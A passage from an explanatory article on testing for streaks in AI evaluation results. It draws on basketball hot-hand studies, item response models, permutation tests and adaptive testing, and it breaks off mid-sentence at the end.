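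The order of tasks can completely hide a strong dependence of each result on the previous one. For example, an agent might gain confidence or useful notes from each success, so that it passes 92% of easy tasks after a pass and 72% after a failure, and 44% of hard tasks after a pass and 24% after a failure. A pass therefore raises its chance of passing the next task by 20 percentage points, whether that task is easy or hard. But if easy and hard tasks alternate, the agent passes 60% of tasks after a pass and 60% after a failure. Most of its passes are on easy tasks, so a hard task usually comes next, which exactly cancels the benefit of the success. If the same tasks came in random order, the agent would pass 68% after a pass and 48% after a failure.

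An evaluator can make the 1985 assumption true by shuffling the tasks before the system attempts them. Shuffling the results afterwards can't replace this, because it also removes any effect of one outcome on the next.

### Where evaluations get their order

Most AI benchmarks don't come in random order. Many consist of several older collections joined end to end, and the collections often differ in difficulty. In one subject area, *SO-Arena* (2026) assigns difficulty by source, counting questions from ARC-Challenge as easy, those from MMLU-Redux as medium and those from GPQA Diamond as hard. Its 200 mathematics problems fall into tiers of 50, 50, 70 and 30, and the hardest tier comes entirely from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. A results file that kept these tiers together would be a longer version of the 60-task log.

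Grouping problems by school grade can have the same effect. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, includes a set of 168 problems in six grade groups of roughly 30 each. The change in difficulty from one group to the next depends on the model, since a problem for younger children is not necessarily easier for an AI system.

Other tests, such as the AIME, get harder as they go. The difficulty scale in *Less is More Tokens* (2025) puts AIME problems 4 to 6 at level 3, 7 to 9 at level 4, 10 to 12 at level 5 and 13 to 15 at level 6. If an evaluator lists several of these exams one after another, difficulty rises over each exam's 15 problems and drops when the next exam begins.

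When a list of problems goes through several exams that each get harder, easy problems recur throughout it, so position within each exam is a much better guide to difficulty than position in the list. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) reports that a system built on GPT-4o-mini solved 7 of 48 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Because the seven were scattered across the list, the paper concludes that the failures did not cluster in hard positions and came from a general lack of ability. A general lack of ability is plausible at a success rate of 15%, but if the list goes through the exams in turn, a system that could solve only the first problem or two of each exam would also have scattered successes.

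Sorting by topic is another common source of order. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) used the Hopkins statistic to measure how closely the questions in several popular benchmarks group together, based on numerical representations of their text. The statistic is about 0.5 for points scattered at random and close to 1 for tightly grouped ones. It was above 0.6 for every benchmark, or subject within a benchmark, and about 0.9 for the world history questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. A model that lacks knowledge of one topic will probably fail several questions on it, and these may be next to one another, although questions with similar wording aren't always equally hard.

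The testing software can also change the order of tasks. A Hugging Face copy of code from lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, contains a routine that sorts requests by any property the programmer chooses. Sorting by length, for example, lets a computer process texts of similar size together. If longer tasks are harder, the system then attempts the tasks in order of difficulty, even if the final report lists them in another order.

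If the 60 tasks ran side by side and the easy ones finished first, someone watching the results arrive would see the pass rate fall from 90% at the halfway point to 60% at the end, and might think the system had deteriorated.

### Pooling systems and task types

A combined record can look streaky even when none of its parts are. This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern within every group disappears or reverses when an analyst combines the groups.

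Wardrop (1995), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Hot Hand in Basketball*, gives an example from the Boston Celtics. A fouled player often gets two free throws in a row, so each pair offers a simple test of whether success follows success. Over two seasons, Larry Bird and Rick Robey had these records:

| | Second shot in after a hit | Second shot in after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 251 of 285 (88%) | 48 of 53 (91%) |
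| Robey | 54 of 91 (59%) | 49 of 80 (61%) |
| Both together | 305 of 376 (81%) | 97 of 133 (73%) |

Bird and Robey each shot slightly better after a miss, but when their shots are pooled, they appear to have shot much better after a hit. Bird was the far better shooter. He took 76% of the second shots after a hit but 40% of those after a miss, so the pooled comparison is largely between Bird and Robey.

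The covariance rule explains the size of the effect. Both shots in a pair come from the same player, so a player who is more likely to make the first is also more likely to make the second. Even if neither man's second shot had depended on his first, the combined record would have shown a gap of about ten points. The actual gap is eight points because each man shot slightly better after a miss.

The nine regular Celtics players had a combined free throw success rate of 78.9% after a hit and 74.3% after a miss, a statistically significant difference. Individually, four players did better after a hit and five did better after a miss, and no player's record was convincing evidence of a difference. Wardrop suggests that the combined pattern explains why 68 of 100 basketball fans in an earlier survey believed that a hit improves a player's next free throw. Fans can't remember a separate table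 for each of thousands of players, so they may rely on one combined impression. The shooting data can't test this conjecture about memory.

An analyst of AI evaluations makes the same mistake by combining the logs of a strong and a weak model, or one model's results on programming and law, and then calculating a single pass rate for tasks that follow a pass. Listing repeated attempts at each task one after another has the same effect. The comparison must stay within one system and one kind of task.

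### Drift and feedback

If an analyst avoids pooling and still finds clustering, there are at least three possible reasons. The tasks may have become harder or easier over time, the system may have become better or worse for reasons unrelated to its results, or one success may have made the next more likely.

Free throws nearly eliminate the first possibility because they are all almost equally hard. In *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, Yaari and Eisenmann (2011) analysed about 133,000 pairs of free throws from five NBA seasons. In the combined data, players made the second shot 5 to 7 percentage points more often after a hit than after a miss. When they calculated the rates for each player and then averaged over players, the gap was 1.4 to 4.6 points, depending on the season.

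Pooling may explain part of even this smaller gap. A player who never missed a first shot has no rate after a miss, and one who never hit a first shot has no rate after a hit, so the two averages cover slightly different players. A permutation test that avoids this problem by shuffling each player's second shots separately gave p-values of 0.015 or less in four of the five seasons and 0.08 in the other. This is good evidence that something besides difficulty and differences between players contributed to the gap.

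Yaari and Eisenmann speculate that players mostly have better and worse periods, because of injuries or practice, for example. Their main statistical argument is that players who seemed streaky in one season were no more likely than others to seem streaky in the next. If responding to success were a fixed trait, they should have been more likely to.

This argument is weak. The average player had only about 60 pairs per season, so the standard error of one player's gap was about 13 points. A stable difference of a few points between players would be very hard to detect from one season to the next. If success helped all players equally, there would be no stable differences. The typical player also shot only one pair per game, which makes it hard to trace good and bad periods. A later study, *Hot Shots*, found that the small effect in free throws more than doubled after longer streaks of hits.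 Both explanations fit this result, because a longer streak is a stronger sign of a good period and also gives success more opportunity to build on itself.

More data of the same kind may not show whether streaks come from earlier successes or from differences between sessions. Suppose each session starts with an urn containing one ball marked "pass" and one marked "fail". After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same kind, so each success makes further successes more likely. The probability of three passes in a row is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ = ¼. Now suppose instead that success has no effect, but each session has its own fixed success probability p, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of three passes is the average of p³, which is also ¼. In both cases, any particular sequence of s passes and f failures has probability s! f! / (s + f + 1)!, so an evaluator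 could not tell the two processes apart even with the results of a million sessions.

Statisticians have long known about this problem from research on accidents and disease. They called it *true contagion* when one event causes another and *apparent contagion* when some people or places have a higher risk. According to *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016), one pair of researchers started from differences in risk in 1920 and another started from contagion in 1923. The mathematician William Feller pointed out in 1943 that both pairs had arrived at the same distribution for the number of events.

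The economist James Heckman faced the same question about employment: does having a job make a person more likely to have one later, or are some people just more likely to work? Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first *true state dependence* and the second *spurious state dependence*. He describes four kinds of urn, each with a counterpart in AI evaluation:

| Urn | Counterpart in an evaluation | Do past outcomes help predict the next? | Do they affect the next? |
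|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same urn, and it never changes | One steady system on equally hard tasks | No | No |
| People have different urns, which never change | Combined logs of systems with different success rates | Yes | No |
| Drawing a red ball adds more red balls | A system that benefits from its own successes | Yes | Yes |
| After each draw, someone replaces some of the balls at random | Difficulty or ability that drifts whatever the results | Yes | No |

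Long individual histories can rule out some of these. For example, if a worker's chance of employment stays the same throughout life, past jobs have had no effect on it. In his data on married women, Heckman found that past employment affected later employment for those beyond their childbearing years, but that methods that poorly accounted for differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect.

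Drift is harder to exclude because feedback, in which past results change a system's later chances, can produce the same kinds of record. A long record can distinguish simple versions of the two. If a system's success probability switches at random between a high and a low level, the last several outcomes all help to show which level it is at. If each outcome affects only the next one, older outcomes add nothing once the latest is known. But feedback may also depend on many earlier outcomes. For any pattern of drift, an analyst could in principle calculate the probability of a pass given all earlier outcomes. A system whose past results *caused* its chances to follow those probabilities would produce exactly the same kinds of record as the drift.

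Some drift in success rates is likely even when difficulty is constant. *A couple of thoughts regarding the hot hand fallacy fallacy* (2018) questions whether a constant success probability is a sensible null hypothesis for athletes. Their ability changes over months and years, so it would be odd if it never changed over shorter periods. In the NBA data, the second shot of a pair went in 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the first, perhaps because the first served as practice. A constant probability is more plausible for an AI model with fixed weights that starts each task afresh. Changes in its settings or in the service that runs it can still cause drift.

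In the 60-task log, the drop from 27 passes to 9 would look the same if all the tasks had been equally hard and a faulty update had come halfway through. Only the difficulty labels show that the second half was harder.

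## Testing for streaks with difficulty held fixed

The analysis of the 60-task log depended on knowing which tasks were easy and which were hard. Real logs seldom have such reliable difficulty labels, so an analyst usually has to estimate each task's difficulty, convert it into a success probability for the system under test, and check whether the outcomes cluster more than those probabilities imply.

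### From difficulty to success probability

An *item response model*, a standard tool in educational testing, gives the success probability as a function of the system's ability and the task's difficulty. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, has one number θ for each system's ability and one number β for each task's difficulty:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of passing. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing (the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a failure) by e, about 2.7. The chance of passing depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − β, so the analyst can put the scale's zero anywhere, for example at the average ability.

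A system that passes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, as in the 60-task log, is 2.2 units above the easy tasks and 0.85 units below the hard ones. The hard tasks are therefore about 3 units harder. A system one unit weaker would pass 77% of the easy tasks and 14% of the hard ones. An analyst can thus estimate difficulties from the results of some systems and calculate how a different system should do on each task. (Some testing programs also use the model to choose the next task, which creates problems of its own.)

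### Three ways to estimate difficulty

The best evidence of how hard a task is for AI systems is usually how other AI systems did on it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fitted a two-parameter item response model to many AI systems' results on several benchmarks. This kind of model estimates each task's difficulty and how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. They had results for only 51% of the possible pairs of system and task, but even fewer were enough to rank the tasks by difficulty in nearly the same order. When they deleted half of those results at random and refitted the model, the rank correlation between the new and original difficulties was above 0.97. When they deleted 70%, it was 0.94.

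A simpler way to estimate a task's difficulty is to take the share of systems that passed it. This works if every system attempted every task. If only strong systems attempted a task, its pass rate makes it look easier than it is, whereas an item response model accounts for which systems attempted it. Neither method reveals much about the difficulty of a task that no system has passed, since it could be slightly or vastly too hard. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their analysis of Cybench.

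The second source of difficulty estimates is the time people need to complete a task. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do its tasks and records how long they take. Liu and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in how difficult METR's tasks were for AI models. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

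That is a close fit, but the tasks range from seconds to many hours. Among tasks of similar length, human time predicts success much less well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks had a 50% success probability, differences between tasks would account for two-thirds of the variation in outcomes within this band. In a log that listed these tasks in long blocks, from the always-passed to the always-failed, the pass rate would be about 67 percentage points higher after a pass than after a failure, even though all the tasks had the same difficulty label.

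Human time is also hard to compare across fields. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that the task length at which models succeed half the time is 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. An analyst who used one time scale for a log containing both kinds of task would badly misjudge their difficulty. Human time may be useless even within a field. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate.

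Before using human time as a measure of difficulty, an analyst can check how strongly it predicts model failure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's original tasks, doubling the human time typically multiplies those odds by about 1.8.

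The third source is the task itself, the only source available before anyone has attempted it. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimated the difficulty of coding tasks from agents' results and trained a model to predict it from the problem statement, the code, the tests and the reference solution. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On tasks held back from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the predicted difficulties gave an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.945 for difficulties estimated from the results themselves.

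The figure of 0.841 is less impressive than it looks. A baseline that ignores the tasks and predicts each agent's average success rate already gets 0.718, because some agents are much better than others. When Ge and colleagues predicted results on a whole benchmark excluded from training, their best AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with about 0.91 using difficulties estimated from results.

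*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) makes the same criticism of AUC and measures the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty within a benchmark, which is more relevant. The data covered 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The correlation was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.225 for a new benchmark. Task length alone gave about 0.1. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in difficulty, so adjusting for such predictions would leave most of the false clustering in a sorted list.

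Difficulty predictions based on a task's text also miss tasks that are hard because they are broken. One SWE-bench Verified task omits information that the solver needs, and agents passed it only 9% of the time, although Krsteski and Meyer's model had predicted average difficulty. They suggest using such gaps between predicted and actual difficulty to find broken tasks. For a streak analysis, it is enough to know that the task is hard, and results from other systems show this even if nobody has found the fault.

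Other systems' results are the best measure of task difficulty when testing for streaks. The time humans take can separate tasks of very different lengths. Predicting difficulty from a task's text takes little effort, but on present evidence the predictions are too weak to hold difficulty fixed. An evaluator with new tasks would do better to run a few other models on them first.

### Circular estimates and wrong ones

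A task's difficulty rating must not depend on the outcomes being tested. This can happen if someone assigns difficulty labels after seeing the results, or includes the tested record in the data for the item response model, so that each pass makes its own task look a little easier. If other systems' results are used to estimate difficulty, they should come from separate runs, because an outage that hit all the systems at once would otherwise count as difficulty.

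The analyst may still estimate the system's overall ability θ from the tested record. This estimate is constant across the record, so it can't account for a streak.

Estimates that avoid circularity can still be wrong. Write p̂ₜ for the estimated success probability on task t, as opposed to the true one, pₜ. The *residual* is the outcome minus the estimate, Xₜ − p̂ₜ. If outcomes are independent given true difficulty, the rule for outcomes from the previous section becomes a rule for residuals:

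Cov(Xₜ − p̂ₜ, Xₜ₊₁ − p̂ₜ₊₁) = Cov(pₜ − p̂ₜ, pₜ₊₁ − p̂ₜ₊₁).

Errors in the difficulty estimates produce false clustering only if neighbouring tasks tend to have errors in the same direction. If the tasks were in random order, neighbouring errors are unrelated, and their main effect is to make the test less sensitive.

Even random errors in difficulty labels can leave a false correlation between neighbouring outcomes when tasks are sorted by difficulty. Suppose someone labels a long version of the 60-task log, with all the easy tasks first, and gets one label in five wrong at random. The tasks labelled easy then have an average success probability of 78%, and those labelled hard 42%. Both figures are too low for the first half, where the true probability is always 90%, and too high for the second half. Adjusting for these labels therefore reduces the correlation only from 0.375 to 0.18. In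 a log of 200 tasks, that remaining false correlation would usually look significant.

### Shuffling within difficulty bands

The easiest way to hold difficulty fixed is to change the permutation test so that outcomes move only between tasks of similar difficulty. The analyst groups the tasks into difficulty bands and shuffles the outcomes within each band, keeping the tasks in their original order. After each shuffle, the program counts the runs in the whole record. The analyst then calculates the p-value as before.

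In the 60-task log, the program separately shuffles the 27 passes and 3 failures among the 30 easy tasks and the 9 passes and 21 failures among the 30 hard ones. The runs formula gives an average of 1 + 2 × 27 × 3/30 = 6.4 runs for the easy tasks and 1 + 2 × 9 × 21/30 = 13.6 for the hard ones. In 34% of shuffles, the first half ends with the same outcome that begins the second half, so two runs merge into one. The expected number of runs in the whole log is 6.4 + 13.6 − 0.34 = 19.7, with a standard deviation of about 2.5.

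The log has 20 runs. With a p-value of about 0.6 instead of 0.0057, the clustering is gone.

Two things weaken this result. First, the test uses only sixty tasks. By Ritzwoller and Romano's formula, a test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting dependence only if the pass rate after a pass differs from the pass rate after a failure by about 32 percentage points. Second, all the easy tasks are in one half of the log, so the difficulty bands coincide with periods of time. Shuffling within bands never compares the first half with the second, so it would not have revealed a faulty update that made the system worse halfway through.

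With more varied tasks, the analyst has to choose the number of bands. Suppose the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and the tasks are in order of difficulty. Without adjustment, the pass rate in a long record would be 33 percentage points higher after a pass than after a failure. Five equally wide bands would shrink this false gap to about two points. More bands would reduce it further, but each would hold fewer tasks to shuffle, and a band with one task contributes nothing. If the record covers several sessions, the analyst should shuffle within each combination of session and band, which makes the groups even smaller.

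### Simulating the record

An analyst who has a success probability for every task doesn't need difficulty bands. A program randomly draws a pass or failure for each task in the original order, using that task's probability. It does this 9,999 times and compares the real record with the simulated ones. The simulated records have the same length and the same difficult stretches as the real one, so the test also allows for streak selection bias.

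The number of runs is a poor statistic for this test. In simulated versions of the 60-task log, the number of passes varies as well as their order, and the number of runs has a standard deviation of about 4.1, compared with 2.5 when the program shuffles within bands. The average product of neighbouring residuals is a better statistic. It is positive when a system tends to do better than expected, or worse than expected, on two tasks in a row.

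Simulation uses success probabilities from outside the record, so unlike shuffling within bands, it can detect a change in the system that coincides with a change in difficulty. This also means that it depends on those probabilities being right. If they are too low for this system throughout, the system will seem to do better than expected after both successes and failures.

Pelechrinis and Winston (2022) controlled for shot difficulty in *The hot hand in the wild*, a study of two NBA seasons with about 200,000 shots each. They trained a neural network to predict whether a shot would go in from its distance and type, the position of the nearest defender, the players involved, and the shooter's dribbles and time on the ball. They predicted each season's shots with a network trained only on the other season, so that no shot was used to predict itself. For 153 players, they compared the success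 rate after one to four hits in a row with the rate in simulations of the same shots based on the network's predictions. They then measured the network's general error for each player on a random sample of that player's shots and subtracted it from the difference.

Kemba Walker, for example, hit 51.6% of his shots after three hits in a row, compared with 37.6% in the simulations, a difference of 14 points. On a random sample of his shots, he hit 41.0% against a predicted 38.3%, so the network's predictions for him were 2.7 points too low in general. Subtracting that error leaves an effect of 11.3 points.

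| Hits in a row | Players counted as streaky | Average effect for these players (points) | Standard error for a typical player (points) | Average effect for all 153 players (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | +1.5 | 2.3 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 30 | +2.7 | 3.5 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 29 | +4.4 | 5.5 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 41 | +5.8 | 8.7 | −2.2 |

(The standard errors follow from the average number of shots per player and a success rate of 45%.)

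Pelechrinis and Winston conclude that some players are streaky, although the average player is not. At the 5% level, chance alone should produce about eight streaky players, and they put the probability of it producing 24 or more below one in a million.

The table gives reason to doubt this. A player's effect has to be at least 1.6 standard errors above zero to be significant at the 5% level, yet the average effect among the supposedly streaky players is less than one standard error. For Walker after a single hit, the paper reports an effect of 2.5 points as significant at the 0.1% level, but with 333 shots, luck alone moves a success rate by about 2.7 points. The significance test probably counted the variation between simulations but not the luck in the player's real shots. These counts are therefore not good evidence that players are streaky, though some may well be.

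The negative average for all players is based on many more shots, so it is harder to attribute to luck. Pelechrinis and Winston describe it as regression to the mean, but that would return players to their expected rate, not push them below it. Defenders may pay more attention to a player who has just scored, in ways that the distance to the nearest defender doesn't capture.

The paper also reports that a test that ignored shot difficulty and shuffled each player's shots within games found no streaky players. This is a weaker argument for adjusting for difficulty than it appears, because the two tests differ in more than that adjustment. At the 5% level, a test of 153 players should have flagged about eight even if every player's shots were independent.

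### Regressing on recent residuals

A third test asks directly whether recent form helps predict the next outcome. For each task, the analyst averages the residuals of the last few tasks in the same session, here written Hₜ, and fits

Xₜ = a + b × Hₜ + c × p̂ₜ + error.

If outcomes are independent and the probabilities are right, then a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A positive b means the system does better than expected after it has been doing better than expected. The usual formulas for the uncertainty of b are unreliable in short records, so it is safer to fit the same regression to simulated records and count how often b is at least as large as the observed value.

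Residuals are useful because they account for difficulty. In an example from Bocskocsky and colleagues, the basketball player Thaddeus Young makes all five of his shots, but they are easy ones with an expected rate of 87%, so he is 13 percentage points above expectation. Klay Thompson makes only three out of five, but his shots are harder, with an expected rate of 35%, so he is 25 percentage points above expectation.

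They applied this method to more than 83,000 NBA shots from the 2012–13 season, when cameras recorded the position of the ball and every player 25 times a second. They estimated each shot's difficulty from its location and type, the defenders, the state of the game and the shooter. The shift to harder shots after recent success was small. A player who had made one more of his last four shots took his next shot from about seven inches further away and was 1.4 percentage points more likely to take his team's next shot.

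The estimated effect of those recent hits on the next shot depended heavily on the adjustment for difficulty:

| What the regression allowed for | Effect of one more hit in the last four shots (points) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| The player's general ability only | −0.28 | No |
| Difficulty of the current shot | −0.60 | Yes |
| Difficulty of the current and past shots, combined as residuals | +0.53 | Yes |
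| Difficulty of the current and past shots, past difficulty as a separate variable | +0.34 | No |

Bocskocsky and colleagues found a slightly negative raw effect that could easily be chance. Adjusting only for the difficulty of the current shot produced an apparent "cold hand". When they also adjusted past shots for difficulty, using residuals, they found a small hot hand of 0.53 percentage points, a relative gain of about 1.2% for a typical player who hits 45% of his shots.

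The last row of the table casts doubt on this result. A residual is past success minus past expected success, so the third regression forces their weights to be equal and opposite. The paper's fourth regression lets them differ. The weight on past success is 0.013 and not significant, while the weight on past expected success is −0.22. A player who had recently taken easy shots therefore did worse than predicted on his next one, whether or not the easy shots had gone in.

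Past difficulty should have no such effect if the estimated probabilities are right. Its large weight suggests that the estimates had errors that lasted from one shot to the next. This also explains the cold hand. Players who have hit several shots in a row have often had easy ones, so past success is partly a proxy for past ease. An analyst of AI evaluations should therefore include past success and past expected success separately. If their weights are far from equal and opposite, the difficulty estimates need more work before anyone interprets the streaks.

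In *Hot Shots*, Robert Lantis and Erik Nesson analyzed about 2.1 million shots from twelve NBA seasons and found no hot hand in ordinary play. They put the characteristics of the current and previous shots directly into the regression because they thought a single predicted difficulty would bias the result. With controls for only the game and the player, a hit seemed to lower the chance of hitting the next shot by 1.1 percentage points. The effect was almost exactly zero once they also included the previous shot's characteristics, the most important of which was the type of shot. After three hits in a row, players were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hit the next shot.

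Lantis and Nesson measured each player's ability by his success rate in his other games. A rate that includes the current game creates a bias, because if the player's past shots went better than his average, his remaining shots must have gone worse. The same bias arises when an AI system's ability is estimated from the record being tested, although it is small in a long record.

All three studies fit the view that, once difficulty is held fixed, an average player's recent hits make very little difference to his next shot during a game. Estimates of the effect of a single hit range from −1.4 to about +0.5 points, and small errors in measuring difficulty could explain why they differ.

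### Repeating the same tasks

The fourth test doesn't require estimating difficulty. The evaluator gives the system the same tasks in many sessions, each time in a new random order, and compares results only within the same task. If the system passes a task more often after several passes than after several failures, the task's difficulty can't be the reason. To compute a p-value, the program shuffles outcomes only among attempts at the same task. Every session has to start from a fresh copy of the system with no memory of earlier sessions, or it may remember the solutions.

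*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can change when an analyst compares attempts only within the same task. The paper studies programs that monitor an agent and predict whether it will fail. In one example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A predictor that ignores the agent's behavior and assigns each task its failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task it does no better than chance, because it makes the same prediction for every attempt. Across a whole benchmark, such a predictor had an AUC of 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks.

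Repeating tasks is expensive, and a task that the system always passes or always fails provides no information about streaks, however often it is repeated. In two sets of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found mixed outcomes on only 41% and 35% of the tasks. The chance that r attempts at a task with success probability q include both a pass and a failure is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For ten attempts, this is 99.8% at q = 0.5 but only 40% at q = 0.95. An evaluator can avoid most of the cost by first running each task a few times and then repeating only those with intermediate success rates.

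Repeating a few tasks would have settled the main question about the 60-task log. If the evaluator had mixed ten of the easy tasks from the first half into the second half, with no memory carried over, a steady system would have passed about nine of them. A system that a faulty update had reduced to a 30% success rate would have passed about three. If the evaluator had counted seven or more passes as steady, the chance of misclassifying either system would have been about 1%.

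Repeating the same task removes differences in difficulty but not changes in the system. If the system performs better in some sessions than in others, its passes will still cluster.

### Difficulty that nobody measured

Most logs contain no repeated tasks, so a streak in them could have come from some unmeasured feature that made the tasks easier. No adjustment can rule this out completely, but the analyst can calculate how large the hidden differences in difficulty would have to be to explain the streak.

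Suppose the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.1 after adjusting for difficulty, and the average variance of an outcome is 0.2. For hidden difficulty to explain this correlation, the errors in estimated success probability would need a covariance of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 between neighbouring tasks. This requires errors of about 14 percentage points that stay in the same direction over long stretches of tasks, or larger errors if neighbouring ones are only loosely related. Such errors are quite likely when difficulty is predicted from the text of the tasks, but less likely when it is based on the results of many systems.

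In *Hot Shots*, Lantis and Nesson measured how much the estimated effect of one hit on the next shot changed as they added controls. They then calculated how much further it could change if unmeasured factors were related to success in a similar way to the controls. This put the effect between −0.05 and +0.3 percentage points. Even the upper limit is tiny, though the assumption about unmeasured factors is hard to verify.

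AI evaluators have a better check than basketball researchers, because many systems can attempt exactly the same tasks. The analyst calculates residuals for several other systems that attempted the tasks separately, then arranges those residuals in the order in which the tested system attempted the tasks. If they cluster at the same positions as the tested system's residuals, the cause is in the tasks, because the tested system's form could not have affected the other systems' results.

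For example, a system might pass 15 tasks in a row, each with an estimated success probability of 60%, when the expected number of passes was nine. If six other systems, also with an average estimated probability of 60%, attempt the same 15 tasks, they should pass about 54 of their 90 attempts, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. If they pass 75, the tasks were easier than estimated and the streak needs no further explanation. If they pass 55, the tasks were not unusually easy for AI systems in general.

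The systems used to check the difficulty estimates must not be the ones used to make them. Fitting the item response model makes each task's residuals average about zero across the systems in the fit, so those residuals would never reveal a hidden easy stretch. With twelve other systems, the analyst can use six to estimate difficulty and six to check it. The other systems should also have run at different times or in different orders from the tested system, so that an outage is less likely to affect the same tasks for all of them.

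Six systems may provide less evidence than six independent ones would, because the performance of different models is correlated, as METR notes, and models from one company are likely to have similar strengths. The opposite problem is that some difficulty is specific to one system. If a system's training data happened to contain the solutions to a group of neighbouring tasks, those tasks would be easy only for that system, and the check would wrongly indicate that the streak did not come from the tasks.

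The best comparison is therefore with the tested system itself. The evaluator can run it several times on each task in the streak and on a sample of the other tasks, starting a fresh session for every attempt. If the system does as well on the streak's tasks in fresh sessions as it did during the streak, those tasks were easy for it, whatever the reason. If it does clearly worse, something about the original session helped it.

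## Tests that choose the next task from earlier results

The methods described so far take the list of tasks as given and test whether the outcomes cluster. An adaptive test chooses tasks based on earlier outcomes, giving harder tasks to a system that starts well and easier ones to a system that starts badly. The order of passes and failures therefore depends on the selection rule as well as on the system.

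### How an adaptive test works

An adaptive test needs a bank of tasks whose difficulties are already known. A program estimates the system's ability from the results so far, picks the most informative task that the system hasn't attempted, and updates the estimate with the result. It repeats this until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. Graduate admission exams such as the GRE have used this method.

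*Fisher information* is the usual measure of how much we can learn about ability from a task. In the one-parameter item response model, a task that the system passes with probability P has information P(1 − P). This is highest, at 0.25, when P is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when P is 0.9 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99, because we learn little from a nearly certain outcome. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so reducing it to 0.3 takes about 44 tasks with P at 0.5 or about 123 with P at 0.9.

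In the two-parameter model, each task also has its own *discrimination* a, which measures how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones, and the information is a²P(1 − P). *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this formula to choose tasks for safety tests, so its program tends to pick tasks with high discrimination and difficulty close to the tested system's ability.

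Choosing the most informative task pushes the pass rate towards one half. On a fixed set of tasks of difficulty 0, a system with ability −2 would pass 12% and a system with ability +2 would pass 88%. In an adaptive test with a large enough bank of tasks, both pass about half, the weak system on tasks of difficulty around −2 and the strong one on tasks around +2. Their longest runs are also about equally long, so the difference in ability shows up in the difficulty of the tasks, not in the pass rate or the longest run.

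The start of the test is an exception. While a system has only passes, a higher ability estimate always fits its results better, so there is no finite best estimate. The procedure analysed in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) therefore keeps raising the difficulty until the first failure. A strong system that begins with easy tasks will almost always start with a streak of passes.

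### A staircase that hides clustering

A simpler adaptive rule, the *staircase*, makes the next task one unit (a *logit*) harder after a pass and one unit easier after a failure. If the test starts near a steady system's level, the system passes half of its tasks in the long run, since the difficulty would otherwise keep rising or falling. But it passes only about 40% of the tasks that immediately follow a pass, and about 60% of those that immediately follow a failure.

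These figures follow from the steps. Each time a pass raises the difficulty from one level to the next, a failure has to lower it again before another pass can repeat that step. As a result, tasks after a pass are on average half a logit above the system's ability, and tasks after a failure are on average half a logit below it. If every task were exactly half a logit away, the pass rates would be 38% and 62%. The difficulties vary around those averages, which brings the rates to 39.8% and 60.2%.

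Suppose a second system does benefit from success. Its ability is half a logit above its average after a pass and half a logit below after a failure. On tasks that match its average ability, it would pass 62% of those that follow a pass and 38% of those that follow a failure. In the staircase, the harder task after each pass exactly cancels the benefit.

| | Steady system | System that does better after a pass |
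|---|---|---|
| After a pass, on tasks of constant matched difficulty | 50% | 62% |
| After a failure, on tasks of constant matched difficulty | 50% | 38% |
| After a pass, in the staircase | 40% | 50% |
| After a failure, in the staircase | 60% | 50% |
| Average number of runs in a staircase of 200 tasks | 121 | about 100 |

The ordinary runs test assumes random order, which for 100 passes and 100 failures gives an average of 101 runs, with a standard deviation of about 7. The test would typically lead to the wrong conclusions that the steady system alternates too much and that the other system shows no pattern.

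The staircase also shortens streaks. In 200 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of five or more heads in a row is 97%. In a staircase of 200 tasks, the steady system has about a 28% chance of five or more passes in a row, however capable it is. But if the same test starts six logits below the system's ability, the system has an 82% chance of passing the first five tasks because the evaluator chose an easy starting point.

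### Why the ability estimate remains valid

It may seem that a test which gives every system a 50% pass rate can't measure anything. The ability estimate nevertheless remains valid, under conditions that an evaluator can check. The probability of the whole record is a product with two factors for each task:

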